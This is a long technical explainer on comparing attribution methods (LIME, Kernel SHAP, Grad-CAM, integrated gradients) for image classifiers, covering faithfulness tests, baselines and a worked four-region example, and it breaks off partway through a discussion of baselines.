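# How to compare SHAP, LIME, Grad-CAM and integrated gradients as explanations of image classifiers

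## What an attribution map claims, and four ways to test it

An image classifier is a program that takes an image and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "tiger cat", "boxer" or "malignant". The class with the highest score becomes the label. Most classifiers are neural networks. *A Survey on Interpretability in Visual Recognition* (Wan, Gao and colleagues, 2025) describes their common layout, in which a feature extractor turns the pixels into internal numbers called features, and a classifier head turns the features into class scores. Training sets the network's weights, often many millions of them, and nobody writes down a rule that a person could read.

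An attribution map (also called a saliency map or heat map) is an attempt to explain one decision of an image classifier after the fact. It scores each pixel or region of the image by how much it contributed to one output of the model, and software usually draws the scores as a coloured overlay. To make the map, LIME and the model-agnostic form of SHAP repeatedly hide parts of the image and record how the class score changes. Grad-CAM and integrated gradients use gradients from inside the network, which are the rates at which the score would change for a small change in a pixel or an internal activation.

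Attribution maps often disagree. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) cites a study by Krishna and colleagues that compared six attribution methods on four tasks. The median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same ordering of features and 0 means no relation. Anyone with two such maps of one photograph needs to know what each map represents, and then needs a way to test them.

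### Which score the map explains

A map explains the score of one class, the target class, which is usually the class the model predicted. In *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers*, Cai (2025) uses an image for which "tiger cat" and "boxer" are both sensible targets, and also computes a map for "yellow lady's slipper", an orchid that the network rated the least likely class. A good method should not highlight the cat or the dog in the orchid map. A method that does has located the objects in the picture instead of explaining the orchid score.

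Each class also has two scores. The last layer of the network produces a raw number for each class, the logit $z_c$, which can be any size. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities $y_c$ that add up to 1:

$$y_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_i e^{z_i}}$$

With three classes and logits of 5, 3 and 1, the probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. Adding 2 to all three logits doesn't change the probabilities. So if a region of the image raises every logit by 2, a correct map of the target's logit should give that region credit, but a correct map of the target's probability should give it none.

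Lerma and Lucas (2023), in *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?*, point out that two training runs can therefore produce networks with identical probabilities but very different logits. Logit-based maps of the two networks would then differ even though the classifiers behave alike, which is a reason to explain probabilities instead. However, probabilities saturate, so their gradient nearly vanishes when the model is confident. The slope of a class's probability with respect to its own logit is $y_c(1-y_c)$, which is 0.25 at a probability of 0.5 and about 0.001 at 0.999. Lerma and Lucas therefore suggest using logits for Grad-CAM, which suffers from vanishing gradients, and probabilities for integrated gradients, which mostly does not.

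Measured results point the other way. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested maps on networks with a planted trigger and found that the Grad-CAM family did better on probabilities, while methods that integrate gradients did better on logits. The question seems open, because Lerma and Lucas argue mostly from algebra and a planted trigger is unusual evidence. Anyone who leaves each method on its default setting may therefore be comparing a map that explains a probability with one that explains a logit.

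### Regions, and what stands in for a missing one

An image at the common input size of 224 by 224 has 50,176 pixels, and hiding one rarely changes the classifier's prediction. Many methods and most tests therefore work with regions, which are either square patches or superpixels (groups of adjoining, similar pixels that the method hides, shows and scores as one unit).

The network needs a value for every pixel, so hiding a region means replacing it with something else, such as black, a blur or the average colour. This replacement is called the baseline, and no choice of baseline is neutral. Sarpong and Commey treat the baseline as part of a map's meaning because a contribution is always relative to something. A map computed against black therefore measures something different from one computed against a blurred copy.

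The choice of fill affects the tests as much as the maps. In *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations*, Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen (2026) removed patches from breast MRI scans in the order of their Grad-CAM scores, then in random order, and tracked the classifier's confidence. A lower average confidence means that the order reached the important patches sooner. When they filled the patches with black, Grad-CAM scored 0.347, barely better than the random order's 0.355. When they instead cut the patches out of the network's internal computation, Grad-CAM scored 0.336 and the random order 0.512. They suggest that the black fill, which is far darker than anything in a real scan, probably disrupted the model wherever it was placed. A bad fill can therefore make a useful map look no better than a random one. This warning doesn't depend on the classifier's accuracy, which was only 57%.

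### Faithful maps and plausible ones

An attribution map is faithful to the extent that it reflects what the model used, and plausible to the extent that it convinces a person. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argue in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* for keeping the two apart. They write about language models, but their argument applies unchanged to images. Their worst case is a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with a convincing but false explanation.

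Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that people can't judge whether an explanation is faithful by looking at it, because they would already have to know how the model reached its answer, and then they wouldn't need the explanation. Comparing explanations with human annotations doesn't test faithfulness either. Annotations record what the model *should* have used, and a faithful method has to explain wrong predictions as well as right ones. Even an improvement in users' decisions is weak evidence. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions because the better-looking explanations accompany the correct answers, even though the highlights don't show what the model used.

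In *Localization Gains from Explanation Regularization Should Not Be Interpreted as Faithfulness Gains*, Akter, Dalla Mura and colleagues (2026) trained a brain-tumour classifier with and without an extra objective that pushes Grad-CAM maps to move with the image when it is flipped or cropped. The objective raised the share of images in which the highest-scored pixel fell inside the tumour outline from 27.24% to 36.02%, so the new maps would look better to a radiologist. Of three faithfulness scores, one improved (0.73 to 0.78), one got worse (0.36 to 0.41, where lower is better) and one stayed at 0.57. Those changes are no larger than the spread between the five data splits, so the study is best read as finding no gain in faithfulness, without ruling one out.

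In their results for pituitary tumours, both classifiers were right more than 94% of the time, but the highest-scored pixel landed on the tumour in fewer than 13% of images. Grad-CAM may have missed the evidence the classifiers used, or the classifiers may not have needed the tumour. Earlier work on the same dataset had shown that the tumour type is predictable from the surrounding anatomy and the choice of slice. Comparing the map with the tumour's outline doesn't show which of these happened.

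### Four criteria and a four-region example

A small constructed example makes the tests easier to follow. Suppose an image has four regions, A, B, C and D, and the target class gets this score:

$$s = 0.1 + 0.8\,[\text{A or B visible}] + 0.1\,[\text{C visible}]$$

Each bracket counts as 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The full image scores 1.0 and the empty one 0.1. A and B are interchangeable evidence, like a cat's face and striped flank when either is enough to identify it. C raises the score a little, and D has no effect.

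Decisiveness is how well the few highest-scored regions produce the prediction on their own. Showing A alone gives 0.9, so A is decisive, and so is B. The established measurements that fit this idea are sufficiency, which keeps only the top regions and records how much of the score remains, and insertion, which starts from a baseline image and restores regions in order of their scores. "Decisiveness" is not a standard name for a metric. The phrase "decisive saliency map" is used for a variant of RISE, a method that scores pixels by averaging over many randomly masked copies of the image, but there it means a map that emphasises pixels above a threshold.

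Comprehensiveness is the extent to which the marked regions include all the evidence, so that removing them lowers the prediction score. The term is standard, and removal tests measure it. Removing A leaves the score at 1.0 because B is still there, so A is decisive but not comprehensive. Removing both A and B lowers the score to 0.2, and removing C as well lowers it to 0.1, the floor.

The response to anomalies is how a map changes when the image contains something abnormal, whether that is a lesion, an object new to the model or a sticker added by the tester. If the tester puts a bright sticker on D and the score doesn't change, a faithful map should leave D dark. If the score does change, the map should change too, so the test has to record both. *Do Saliency Maps Fail Dense Breasts?* (2026), an audit of maps for mammography, tests whether the classifier uses a lesion separately from whether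 the map highlights it. To test the classifier, it fills in the lesion from the surrounding tissue, measures the drop in the score, and subtracts the average drop from filling in up to five regions of the same shape elsewhere in the breast. Without that result, nobody can tell whether a map that doesn't highlight the lesion is wrong.

Semantic alignment, which the literature mostly calls localisation, is how closely the map matches the object, part or lesion that people have outlined. Unlike the removal tests, it doesn't require running the model again once the map exists. This saves compute, but it also means that alignment measures plausibility rather than faithfulness. Sarpong and Commey point out that a map can match the outline perfectly and still be unfaithful if the model used something outside it. Cai criticises several refinements of Grad-CAM for confusing the ability to locate an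 object with the ability to explain a score. Alignment is still useful once other tests have shown that a map is faithful, because a poor match with the outline then provides information about how the classifier works.

### Why there is no answer key

Nobody has the true attribution for a trained model, so a map can't be checked against it. The training data contain labels but not the reasons for them, and *Does Explainability Transfer?* (Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues, 2026) notes that ground truth independent of human judgement is rarely available outside synthetic settings. Without ground truth, most metrics give only a rough idea of how one method performs relative to others (*XAI-Units*, 2025).

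The difficulty goes deeper than missing data, though. In the four-region example the whole function is known, and there is still more than one reasonable way to fill in the map:

| Scoring rule | A | B | C | D | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop in score when only this region is missing | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Gain in score when only this region is visible | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0 | 1.7 |
| A and B split their joint credit equally | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.9 |

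Every row follows correctly from the formula. The equal split and the split that gives A the whole 0.8 and B nothing both add up to 0.9, the difference in score between the full image and the empty one, so the total is no reason to prefer either. Heat maps assume that different parts of an image contribute independently, as Jacovi and Goldberg point out, but here A's contribution depends entirely on whether B is visible. A single number per region can't express that either region is enough. Images with planted evidence help show where the evidence is, but not how to divide the credit when there is more evidence than the model needs.

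The same redundancy lets the criteria part ways. Take three maps that mark different sets of regions, and suppose that people have outlined A and B as the object:

| Regions marked | Score with only these visible | Score with these removed | Fit to the outline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 1.0 | inside it, but misses B |
| A and B | 0.9 | 0.2 | exact |
| A, B and C | 1.0 | 0.1 | covers it, spills onto C |

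The map that marks only A is best for finding the smallest patch that is enough to produce the prediction. The map that marks all three regions is best for listing everything that must be removed before the prediction collapses, and the map that marks A and B matches the outline exactly. A sticker on D that doesn't change the score would not distinguish the three maps if none of them highlights D. Each test correctly measures a different property.

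Researchers disagree about how much anyone can then claim. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) argues that researchers should not claim faithfulness at all until somebody solves the ground-truth problem. Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail on some input, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input. This graded view seems more useful, as long as the claim stays close to the test. For example, somebody else can check the claim that blurring the tenth of the image that this map scores highest cut the probability of "boxer" from 0.9 to 0.3.

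## Producing maps with LIME and SHAP: hiding regions and watching the score

LIME and Kernel SHAP, the model-agnostic form of SHAP, run the classifier on an image hundreds or thousands of times, hiding different regions each time. They then fit a formula to the scores, which gives each region one number. Neither needs access to the network's internals, so both work on a classifier that only takes in images and returns scores. They differ mainly in how much weight they give each run in the fit.

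### LIME step by step

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, which is short for Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, set out what the standard software does with an image:

1. An algorithm called quickshift divides the image into superpixels. In their experiments it produced about 60 per image.
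2. For each trial, LIME tosses a fair coin for every region. It keeps the region or replaces it with the region's own average colour, depending on the toss. The default is 1,000 trials.
3. The classifier scores each of these altered images.
4. Each trial gets a weight for its closeness to the original. If $h$ of the $d$ regions are hidden, the weight is

$$\pi = \exp\left(-\frac{(1-\sqrt{1-h/d})^2}{2\nu^2}\right)$$

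5. LIME fits a linear formula, $\beta_0 + \sum_j \beta_j z_j$, to the scores, where $z_j$ is 1 if region $j$ is visible and 0 if it isn't. The fit minimises the weighted squared error, plus a small penalty on large coefficients.
6. The coefficient $\beta_j$ is region $j$'s score on the map. Users typically display the five regions with the largest positive coefficients.

In step 4, $\nu$ is the kernel width, which is 0.25 by default. At that width, an image with a tenth of its regions hidden has a weight of 0.98, one with half hidden has 0.50, and one with nine tenths hidden has 0.02. A smaller width makes the fit depend more on images close to the original.

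Other versions of LIME change several of these steps. Ribeiro and colleagues' original first drew the number of visible regions at random, filled the hidden ones with grey, and limited the explanation to a fixed number of regions, 10 in their photograph example. The Python library Xplique defaults to 150 trials and measures closeness with a different distance and a kernel width of 45, which isn't on the same scale as 0.25. The R version that tidymodels distributes sets a target of 50 superpixels and fills with grey. Because the defaults differ, "LIME with default settings" specifies a method only if the paper also names the software.

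### Shapley values

SHAP takes its rule from cooperative game theory, where Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide a team's winnings among its members. For images, the regions are the members and the class score is the winnings. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, turned this into a general method for explaining predictions. With $M$ regions in the set $N$, and $v(S)$ for the score when only the regions in $S$ are visible, the Shapley value of region $i$ is

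$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The formula corresponds to a procedure in which we start from the empty image, reveal the regions one at a time in random order, and record how much the score rises when region $i$ appears. The Shapley value of region $i$ is the average rise over all possible orders.

In the earlier example, where the score is $s = 0.1 + 0.8\,[\text{A or B visible}] + 0.1\,[\text{C visible}]$, the four regions can be revealed in 24 orders. Revealing A raises the score by 0.8 in the 12 orders where A comes before B and adds nothing in the other 12, so A's value is the average, 0.4. B's value is also 0.4, C's is 0.1 and D's is 0.

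These values have three properties that Lundberg and Lee considered desirable. Local accuracy means that the values plus the empty image's score add up to the full image's score (here 0.9 + 0.1 = 1.0). Missingness means that a feature absent from the original input gets no credit. Consistency means that if the model changes so that a region adds at least as much as before in every combination, the region's value can't fall. Lundberg and Lee showed that among explanations that add up one number per feature, only Shapley values have all three properties.

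That result applies only after someone has decided what to put in place of a hidden region. Sarpong and Commey distinguish three choices: one fixed fill, an average over fills from a reference set, and an average over fills that are likely given the visible part of the image. The last two agree only if the features are statistically independent, and neighbouring regions of a photograph almost never are. Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with fills that depend on the visible part. To make it practical, they suggested assuming that the features are independent, and also that the model is linear, which allows a single average fill. The Shapley values therefore depend on the fill, so a claim that a map shows them is incomplete unless it states which fill was used.

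Lundberg and Lee also compared SHAP with human judgement. In one test, 52 people read about three men who earned money according to their best individual score on a quiz. The men scored 5, 4 and 0, so the profit was $5, which the Shapley formula splits into $3, $2 and $0. In this test and one about symptoms of illness, people's answers matched SHAP much better than they matched LIME or DeepLIFT, another attribution method. This is decent evidence that Shapley values divide credit in a way people find fair when they know the whole rule, but not that a SHAP map of a neural network is faithful.

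### Kernel SHAP

An image with 50 regions has $2^{50}$ subsets of visible regions, about 1.1 quadrillion. A computer that classified 1,000 images a second would need more than 35,000 years to score them all. Any Shapley map of such an image is therefore an estimate from a tiny sample of subsets.

Kernel SHAP makes the estimate with the same kind of linear fit as LIME. Lundberg and Lee found that the fit gives exact Shapley values if it covers every subset, has no penalty on the coefficients, and weights a trial with $s$ visible regions by

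$$w(s) = \frac{M-1}{\binom{M}{s}\,s\,(M-s)}$$

With four regions, trials that show one or three of them have weight 0.25, and trials that show two have weight 0.125. The formula divides by zero for trials that show none or all of the regions, so the fit must match those two scores exactly. This requirement gives the explanation its local accuracy.

LIME gives an image less weight as more of it is hidden, whereas Kernel SHAP gives high weight to images with very few or nearly all regions hidden and low weight to those with about half hidden. With 50 regions, the 100 images that show or hide exactly one region carry 23% of Kernel SHAP's total weight, excluding the images with all or none of their regions hidden. Kernel SHAP gives an image that shows a single region the same weight as one that hides a single region, but LIME gives it almost no weight.

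According to the SHAP library's documentation, Kernel SHAP runs $2M + 2048$ trials by default for an image with $M$ regions, which is 2,148 for 50 regions. Since version 0.47.0, the default also selects only 10 features, here regions, for the final fit. With 50 regions, the default map therefore has 40 at zero, including some that may contribute. Two Kernel SHAP maps of the same image can differ just because they were made with different versions of the library.

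### How settings reverse the ranking

The four-region example shows how much LIME's result depends on its settings. Suppose each region is visible with probability $p$, independently of the others, and all trials count equally. With enough trials, a region's coefficient is the average score with it visible minus the average score with it hidden. The score always includes the 0.8 when A is visible, but when A is hidden it includes the 0.8 only if B is visible, which happens with probability $p$. So A and B each get a coefficient of $0.8 - 0.8p$, or $0.8(1-p)$, while C gets 0.1 for any $p$.

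At $p = 0.5$, A and B get 0.4 each, the same as their Shapley values. Once $p$ exceeds 0.875, C outranks both, because when most of the image is visible, B is nearly always there to replace A, and hiding A rarely lowers the score. As $p$ approaches 1, each region's coefficient approaches the drop in score when only that region is hidden, and as $p$ approaches 0, it approaches the gain when only that region is visible.

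The kernel width can have the same effect, because a narrow kernel discounts trials that hide a lot. The table uses LIME's weight formula on all 16 versions of the four-region image, without the penalty on large coefficients:

| Method and settings | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Linear fit, $p = 0.5$, equal weights | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Linear fit, $p = 0.9$, equal weights | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0 |
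| LIME weights, $p = 0.5$, width 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.09 | −0.01 |
| LIME weights, $p = 0.5$, width 0.1 | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.11 | 0.01 |

The order flips at a width of about 0.137. D has no effect on the score, but it gets a small coefficient in the last two rows because the fit uses uneven weights to approximate an either-or rule with a straight line. At the default width, the fitted formula predicts 1.09 for the full image, which scores 1.0, so local accuracy fails.

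The kernel matters less in images with many regions. With 60 regions, fair coin tosses hide close to half of them in almost every trial, so the trials get similar weights and only a much narrower kernel would flip the order. Changing $p$ flips the order for any number of regions.

LIME's sampling and kernel settings can therefore reverse a ranking even when the classifier and the image stay the same. Both rankings are valid, but for different questions. C matters most when asking which small change to this image would lower the score, while A and B matter most when asking what the regions contribute across all combinations. If the user doesn't choose between these questions, the software's default settings determine which ranking they get.

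Ribeiro and colleagues suggested checking how well the linear formula reproduces the scores in the trials, and showing the result to the user. With $p = 0.5$ and equal weights, the formula in the example accounts for only 67% of the variation in the score, even with unlimited trials. A low figure like this is a sign that regions interact, and the check takes little computation.

### Other algorithms called SHAP

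Papers also use the name "SHAP" for methods that don't hide regions. Gradient SHAP extends integrated gradients, which adds up the network's gradients between a baseline image and the real one. It draws many baselines from a set of background images instead of using one (SHAP documentation). Deep SHAP builds on DeepLIFT, which passes contributions backwards through the network layer by layer. Deep SHAP averages the result over background images (SHAP documentation). Both methods can give a value for every pixel, and they need access to the network's internals. Their values approximate Shapley values under extra assumptions, which for Deep SHAP are that the features are independent and the network is roughly linear.

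A fourth algorithm, Partition, works through a hierarchy of pixel groups. Most of the library's image classification examples use it (SHAP's *Image examples*).

The choice of SHAP variant affects results. In *Towards Explainable Image Classification*, Hasić reprints insertion scores (higher is better) for several methods on 10,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled images. On the network ResNet-50, the two SHAP variants score almost the same, with 64.7 for Gradient SHAP and 64.5 for Kernel SHAP. On MobileNet-v2, Kernel SHAP scores 13 points higher, at 60.8 against 47.8. Any comparison of SHAP with another method should therefore specify the variant.

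### What LIME converges to

Because LIME samples at random, it's reasonable to ask whether it settles on anything as the number of trials grows. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that it does, and gave an exact expression for the limit. For a very wide kernel the expression reduces to

$$\beta_j = 2\,\bigl(E[f \mid z_j = 1] - E[f]\bigr)$$

where $f$ is the class score and $E$ is the average over fair coin tosses. This is the visible-minus-hidden average from the four-region example in another form.

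Their proof also bounds the number of trials needed, but this bound is far too large to guide practice. It grows with the seventh power of the number of regions and with $e^{4/\nu^2}$, which is about $6 \times 10^{27}$ at the default width. With 1,000 trials on images of handwritten digits, repeated five times, the coefficients were already close to the predicted limit.

Garreau and Mardaoui then applied the result to classifiers simple enough that the right explanation is obvious. One was a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel of a certain shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape fits inside one region, LIME correctly gives that region 1 and all others 0. If the shape crosses $k$ regions, LIME with a wide kernel gives each about $1/2^{k-1}$. For five regions that is 0.0625 each, a total of 0.31, although the five together account for the whole score. Shapley values would be 0.2 each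 and add up to 1.

This dilution can change which object stands out. Suppose a score adds 1.0 for a large shape that spans five regions and 0.2 for a small shape inside one other region. LIME's explanation of a sum is the sum of its explanations of the terms, so each piece of the large shape gets 0.0625 and the small shape gets 0.2. The small shape gets the highest value on the map, though it contributes a fifth as much to the score. With Shapley values, all six regions tie at 0.2. Redundant evidence is diluted in the same way. If any one of five regions is enough for the prediction, LIME gives each of them 0.0625 and the Shapley formula gives each 0.2. Both methods spread the credit across the regions, but LIME's values shrink much faster as the number of regions grows. A reader of either map could mistake five regions that are each sufficient for five that matter little.

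The limit also connects LIME to gradient methods. For a linear classifier, a region's coefficient is the sum, over its pixels, of each pixel's weight times the difference between its original value and its fill. A real network isn't linear, so Garreau and Mardaoui approximated it with a linear model whose weights are the network's average gradient between the original and the filled image. Under that approximation, LIME's coefficient for a region equals the sum of the integrated gradients inside it.

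For each network, they compared the top five regions from both methods on 1,000 images. They used the Jaccard index, the number of shared regions divided by the number of distinct ones, for which random choice gives about 0.05. For small networks on 32-by-32 images, the index fell from 0.99 with one layer to 0.71 with twelve. For three large networks on ordinary photographs, it was 0.43, 0.42 and 0.35, which corresponds to two or three shared regions out of five. This agreement is well above chance but too weak for one method to substitute for the other. Both methods also used the same regions and the same fill, and agreement would probably be lower with each on its usual settings. *Robustness and Usefulness in AI Explanation Methods* (Galinkin, 2022) reports another link between hiding regions and using gradients. Agarwal and colleagues found that a variant of LIME for continuous data gives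 the same explanation on average as SmoothGrad, which averages gradient maps over noisy copies of the image, if both use the same noise.

### Region borders and segmentation

Neither LIME nor Kernel SHAP can show anything smaller than a region. If a region contains a cat's ear and some of the sofa behind it, both get the same colour on the map. In the shape detector, the credit halves when a region border crosses the shape, even if only a sliver falls on the other side.

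Hasić measured the effect of segmentation in doctoral work from 2025. The test kept the attribution method the same, a version of SHAP based on random sampling, and changed only the algorithm that drew the regions. One was quickshift. The other was SLIC, which groups pixels into compact clusters by colour and position. In the table, each cell gives quickshift first and SLIC second:

| Network | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Seconds per image |
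|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNet-v2 | 80.9 / 77.8 | 20.9 / 21.4 | 16.1 / 15.0 |
| ResNet-18 | 61.6 / 55.4 | 8.0 / 9.0 | 7.9 / 13.8 |
| ResNet-50 | 82.3 / 80.7 | 24.2 / 23.8 | 25.2 / 36.5 |
| ViT-b16 | 81.8 / 76.8 | 16.9 / 20.5 | 7.3 / 18.0 |

Quickshift did better on insertion for all four networks and on deletion for three. In the insertion scores that Hasić reprints, LIME and Kernel SHAP differ by at most one point on every network except ResNet-50, whereas changing the segmentation on the other three moved the score by 3 to 6 points. The paper doesn't give the number of regions each algorithm produced, so part of quickshift's advantage may come from the size of its regions and not their shape. Either way, comparing LIME with quickshift against Kernel SHAP with SLIC would mix the effect of the method with the effect of the segmentation, so both methods should get the same regions.

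Some evidence has no specific location in the image. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The sepia tint covers the whole image, so no pattern of visible and hidden regions can represent it. A LIME map of this model would still colour some regions, with no sign of the problem.

### Unnatural images and the choice of fill

A typical LIME trial replaces half of a photograph with flat patches. The classifier's training data contained no such images, so its score may reflect the patches as well as the missing content. Sarpong and Commey list such unrealistic inputs among the common causes of failure. Galinkin adds that a dishonest developer could build a model whose explanations are pleasing but don't reflect how it works.

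LIME's default fill can also fail to hide a region. Quickshift builds regions from pixels of similar colour, so replacing a region with its average colour may barely change it. If a classifier recognises a fire engine by a smooth red panel, the panel stays red after the replacement, the score doesn't move, and LIME gives the panel almost no credit. Garreau and Mardaoui point out this risk from their formula. A black fill would remove the red, but the breast MRI experiment by Poolpol and colleagues suggested that black patches can disrupt a classifier wherever they are. Running the method with two quite different fills is a sensible precaution, because regions that rank high under both are safer to report.

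Hidden regions can be filled more realistically, but the explanations become somewhat less repeatable. *Inpainting Insights* (2026) compared ordinary LIME with two variants, LILI and LIME-G, that paint plausible content into the hidden regions. Each method explained 100 images ten times with the regions held fixed. Agreement between the ten rankings, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.889 for ordinary LIME, 0.852 for LILI and 0.723 for LIME-G. The painted content may add randomness, but giving the same answer each time doesn't make an unrealistic fill more faithful.

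### Cost and variation between runs

Nearly all the computing time goes into running the classifier. In 2016 Ribeiro and colleagues needed around 10 minutes to explain one prediction of Inception, a large image network of the time. Balve and Hendrix (2024), in *Interpretable breast cancer classification using CNNs on mammographic images*, timed three methods on a small network that sorts mammogram patches into normal, benign and malignant:

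| Method | Seconds per image | Five runs on the same image |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 0.29 | identical, since it involves no sampling |
| Kernel SHAP | 4.48 | small differences |
| LIME | 50.5 | large differences |

Grad-CAM is inherently faster than the other two because it needs only one pass through the network and back. LIME and Kernel SHAP both run the classifier once per trial, so the elevenfold gap between them depends mostly on how many trials the user requests for each. All three would run faster on current hardware. The study used only 48 test images, and its classifier was 77% accurate overall and weak on malignant cases. Balve and Hendrix judged the differences between runs by eye, from one example image for each method.

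Their finding about LIME seems at odds with the agreement of 0.889 in *Inpainting Insights*. The images, networks and ways of judging agreement all differed, so LIME's repeatability needs to be measured for each model and setting. Several variants aim to improve it, including S-LIME, BayLIME, GLIME and a deterministic version, all cited in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents* (2026).

Fixing the random seed is the most common remedy for maps that change between runs, and the least useful, because it makes the map repeatable but no more accurate. It's better to run the method with several seeds and increase the number of trials until the top regions stop changing. With LIME's default of 1,000 trials, five runs take 5,000 passes through the classifier for one image, or 2.5 million for a test set of 500 images.

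## Producing maps with Grad-CAM and integrated gradients: reading the model's gradients

Grad-CAM and integrated gradients use the network's gradients, which any deep-learning library can compute because training uses them too. They therefore take far fewer passes through the network to produce a map than LIME or Kernel SHAP, which hide regions of the image instead.

### What a gradient measures, and when it vanishes

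In a linear model, a pixel's gradient times its value is the pixel's contribution to the class score. A neural network isn't linear, so the gradient only describes how the score responds to small changes in the current image.

To take a gradient in the four-region example, let each region fade in gradually instead of switching on. If $a$, $b$ and $c$ run from 0 (replaced by the baseline) to 1 (fully visible), the score is

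$$s = 0.1 + 0.8(a + b - ab) + 0.1c$$

This agrees with the earlier formula whenever every region is fully hidden or fully visible. The gradient is $(0.8(1-b),\ 0.8(1-a),\ 0.1,\ 0)$, which equals $(0, 0, 0.1, 0)$ for the full image. A gradient map would mark only C, although A and B together account for 0.8 of the score.

This is called saturation. The image already contains enough evidence that slightly more or less of it doesn't change the score. The gradient correctly shows that dimming A slightly has no effect, but it doesn't measure how much A contributed to the score.

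Trained networks saturate too. In *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*, Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) gradually brightened photographs from black and recorded the score that the image classifier Inception V4 gave to the correct class. The score rose while the image was still very dim and then flattened, so the gradient was small at normal brightness.

### Integrated gradients

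Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method fades the image in from a baseline and averages the gradients along the way. For a pixel with value $x_i$ in the image and $x'_i$ in the baseline, and a class score $F$, the attribution is

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\bigl(x' + \alpha(x - x')\bigr)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

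Here $\alpha$ is the position on a straight path from the baseline to the image. With a black baseline, every pixel has half its brightness at $\alpha = 0.5$.

In the four-region example, all the regions always have the same visibility $\alpha$. A's gradient is then $0.8(1-\alpha)$, which falls steadily from 0.8 to 0 and averages 0.4. B's average is the same, C's gradient is always 0.1 and D's is always 0, so the map is $(0.4, 0.4, 0.1, 0)$. These values add up to 0.9, the difference between the full image's score (1.0) and the baseline's (0.1).

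The attributions from integrated gradients always add up to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. It is the same requirement as SHAP's local accuracy. Completeness holds for any baseline, so a correct total is not evidence that the baseline was sensible.

Software replaces the integral with a sum over $m$ partly faded images. In the version that Sundararajan and colleagues give, the sum takes the gradient at the end of each step, and A's value in the example comes out as $0.4(m-1)/m$:

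| Steps | A | B | C | Total (should be 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.1 | 0.82 |
| 20 | 0.38 | 0.38 | 0.1 | 0.86 |
| 50 | 0.392 | 0.392 | 0.1 | 0.884 |

With one step, the method multiplies the gradient at the finished image by the difference from the baseline, so the saturation problem returns in full. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually bring the total within 5% of its target. They advise checking the total for each image and adding steps if it's off. This check is useful, but errors in different pixels can cancel and leave the total close to its target. The result also depends on where in each step the gradient is taken. In this example, using the midpoint gives A exactly 0.4, even with a single step.

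### Other paths, and the difference from SHAP

Paths other than the straight one also give completeness. If A fades in fully before B starts, A gets 0.8 and B gets 0, and the total is still 0.9. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer the straight path because it gives equal credit to inputs that are interchangeable in the model and have equal values. They proved that no other single path always does so.

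Averages over several paths, such as the Shapley value, can also have this property. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports that other researchers have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims. The paper gives four sets of axioms that single out integrated gradients within a class of methods. Someone who rejects all four sets has no mathematical reason to prefer integrated gradients.

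In the four-region example, integrated gradients and SHAP give the same map, but this depends on how the network scores half-faded regions. Suppose the score responds to B later in the fade, so that $b^2$ replaces $b$. Images whose regions are each fully hidden or fully visible score the same as before, so the Shapley values of A and B stay at 0.4 each. Integrated gradients now gives A 0.533 and B 0.267. Neither map contains an error. They differ because SHAP with a fixed fill uses only images with whole regions hidden, while integrated gradients uses only faded images, and a network can behave differently on the two.

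Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, where the score is the smaller of two inputs. With a baseline of (0, 0) and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it equally. They say that preferring one over the other is somewhat subjective.

### Baseline blindness

Because of the factor $(x_i - x'_i)$, a black pixel always scores zero against a black baseline, however much the model depends on it.

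For example, a model whose score is $1 - x$, where $x$ is the brightness of one pixel, scores highest when that pixel is black. Integrated gradients then gives the black pixel an attribution of $(0-0) \times (-1) = 0$ with a black baseline, but $(0-1) \times (-1) = 1$, the whole score, with a white one.

Sturmfels and colleagues use a photograph of a killer whale to show that integrated gradients with a black baseline leaves the whale's black parts unmarked. They point out that with any single-colour baseline, the method gives no credit to pixels of that colour. The baseline is meant to represent missing information, which shouldn't get credit, but black is often informative. A collapsed lung appears on a chest X-ray as an unusually dark area, so a black baseline would hide some of the evidence a radiologist most wants to see.

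A "zero baseline" is black only when the network takes raw pixel values. Most image pipelines first subtract the average colour of the training set, so an input of zeros is a uniform mid-grey.

Sturmfels and colleagues discuss several replacements, and each brings its own problem:

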